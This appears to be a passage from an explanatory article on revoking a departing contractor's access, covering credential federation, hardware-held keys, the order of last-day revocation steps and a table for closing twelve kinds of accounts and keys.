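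A federation rule that a contractor wrote to accept jobs from their private repository keeps working until an administrator deletes it, so the export in step 2 of the reconciliation has to include federation rules. A rule based on names could also accept the wrong repository if someone reused an old name. Since 15 July 2026, GitHub has by default included permanent ID numbers in the statements for new repositories, which lets a rule distinguish between repositories that have used the same name. The IDs are opt-in for older repositories.

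Federation takes work to maintain. *Establishing Workload Identity for Zero Trust CI/CD* (2025) points out that an administrator has to map each repository or job to a role, and that a rule tied to a branch name stops working when a team reorganises its branches. Anthropic adds that a permanent secret earlier in the chain, such as a cloud key that can request identity statements, can undermine federation.

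Short-lived tokens can depend on credentials that last longer. The CMS collaboration, which runs a particle detector at the physics laboratory CERN, has moved from certificates to short-lived tokens. *CMS Token Transition* (2025) explains that a central vault stores a renewable four-week refresh token for each user, and the user holds a one-week credential for the vault. After closing someone's ordinary login, an administrator should therefore check that the vault credential has stopped working too.

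Hugging Face's version removes the stored token from the publishing job described earlier. But jobs can also read restricted models "that the user has access to", according to the company's *Publish models from CI without HF_TOKEN* (2026). A client should check whose access these jobs use before removing a contractor.

None of these sources measures how many leftover credentials federation prevents, but the difference in lifetimes is large. Among the website keys that Demir and colleagues traced, the number still active fell by only a tenth in the first month. A stolen token that expires within an hour stops working long before most owners would react.

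### Keys that stay in hardware

Some jobs and people need a permanent key. The client can keep it in a chip that signs data on request but never releases the key. For a person, the chip may be in a laptop or a small USB security key. A website's signing key is usually kept in a hardware security module, a specialised device that many cloud providers rent out.

Hardware of this kind would have stopped the Coupang developer, an employee, from copying the signing key to use after leaving. But someone with permission to use the key could still have signed false login tokens before their last day. Tokens valid for ten years would still work after that person lost access to the chip, so the login system also has to limit how long any token lasts.

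A contractor who takes a USB security key home can still use it to log in to every server that has its public key on file. Collecting the device helps only if the contractor hasn't registered a second one. Malware on a laptop can also use the security key to sign while the owner is logged in, unless each signature requires a touch. Nobody can copy the private key into a backup or a notebook, but the client still has to delete the public keys from its servers.

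### The order of work on the last day

In the last two weeks the manager and the contractor can go through the accounts together, move the jobs and copy any files from systems that only the contractor controls. On the last day, the best order is to close first whatever could create more access:

1. Delete the app permissions and tokens that would start working again if someone reactivated the account.
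2. Disable the central account, then end its sessions and revoke its refresh tokens.
3. Remove the contractor from applications outside single sign-on, and collect the laptop, badge and security keys.
4. Deactivate the cloud keys and other keys the contractor could have copied.
5. Change the shared passwords.
6. Search the logs for accounts, keys and federation rules that the contractor created in the last few weeks.

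The team changes shared passwords late in the process because it usually sends the new ones by email or chat, where a contractor who still has access could read them. The log search comes last so that it covers anything created during the earlier steps.

If a dismissal might turn hostile, step 2 has to come first. The tokens in step 1 can wait, as long as someone deletes them before anyone reactivates the account. For clients with Active Directory, Microsoft also recommends resetting the password twice if the account may be compromised, because an attacker can sometimes log in with a stolen scrambled copy of a recent password. Microsoft notes that a remote wipe reaches a laptop only when it is online, so there is good reason to collect the machine in person.

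### Closing the engineer's twelve items

Suppose this time the engineer's manager tells IT about the extension ten days before the engagement actually ends. The items then close in this order, and the client can't fully revoke three of them on its own.

| Item | How it closes | Can the client do it alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Rented GPU server | The engineer copies the files to the client's storage, then deletes the server and any saved disks | No; only the engineer or the rental company can |
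| Directly registered web tool | The engineer hands the work to a colleague and deletes the account | No; it takes the engineer or the tool's maker |
| Model-hub token | The team moves its jobs, the engineer deletes the token, and the client removes the engineer from its group | Only in part; the client can end the token's access to its own files |
| OAuth grant | The document system's administrator deletes it just before disabling the central account | Yes |
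| Central account | IT disables it, ends its sessions and revokes its refresh tokens | Yes |
| Personal access token | The code-site administrator revokes its access after the team moves any job that uses it | Yes, for the client's code |
| SSH key | Administrators remove it from the code site and from both servers | Yes |
| Experiment-tracker key | The workspace administrator deletes it and removes the engineer | Yes |
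| Model API key | The project's administrator disables it, then deletes it | Yes |
| Cloud key | The administrator moves the nightly evaluations to a new key, then deactivates the old one | Yes |
| Signed storage link | It stops working when the administrator deactivates the cloud key | Yes |
| Shared vendor login | The team's lead checks the recovery address and changes the password | Yes |

The rented server comes first because it may hold the only copy of some results and the client has the least control over it. Even if the engineer reports wiping it, the client can't check, so the client should replace any keys that were on its disk.

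The engineer registered for the web tool with a work address. If the engineer stops replying, an administrator can redirect that mailbox and ask the tool's maker to close the account. Deleting the mailbox on the engineer's last day would remove the client's best proof of its claim to the account.

The signed link needs no separate work if the cloud key is shut off on time. If the nightly run can't move off the old key for another week, the link may expire before the key is shut off. The administrator should then restrict the key to the address of the server that runs the evaluations, if the provider allows it, so that the engineer's copy stops working from elsewhere.

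A month later, the administrator deletes any keys that are still disabled. Regular access reviews and an end date on every contractor's account help catch what this process misses.

### Immediate cut-off or a handover period

US employers often disable workers' access before telling them they have lost their jobs. Ars Technica's *Twin brothers wipe 96 gov't databases minutes after being fired* (2026) calls this neither generous nor humane, but attributes it to the risk of leaving dismissed workers with access. The Akhter brothers, employees of a government contractor, showed how much one person could delete in an hour.

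Most contracts end on good terms, and cutting off access suddenly causes its own problems. In the example, the client would lose the help of the only person who can delete the rented server and explain what the scheduled jobs do. An engineer who learns of the decision from a failed login may also be less willing to help afterwards.

A handover rarely requires the contractor to keep all their access. The client can remove administrator rights and write access a week early and leave only read access to documents. After the last day, the contractor can explain a task on a call while a colleague does it. Paying for a few extra days of calls is usually cheaper than leaving a powerful account open in case someone has a question.

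When the client has to choose quickly, it should risk the mistake it can undo. If an administrator deactivates a cloud key too soon, the nightly run fails and someone reactivates the key in the morning. But if the key stays active and its holder deletes the training data, the client may have no copy. The administrator should therefore quickly deactivate most credentials that can delete or copy valuable data. A key that keeps a hospital system or a payment service running is an exception, because even a short outage may do serious harm. In that case, the administrator should create and test the replacement first, even if that takes an hour.

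A client that never let its jobs run on personal keys can close a contractor's access at any time without stopping anyone else's work, whether or not the contractor is leaving on good terms.
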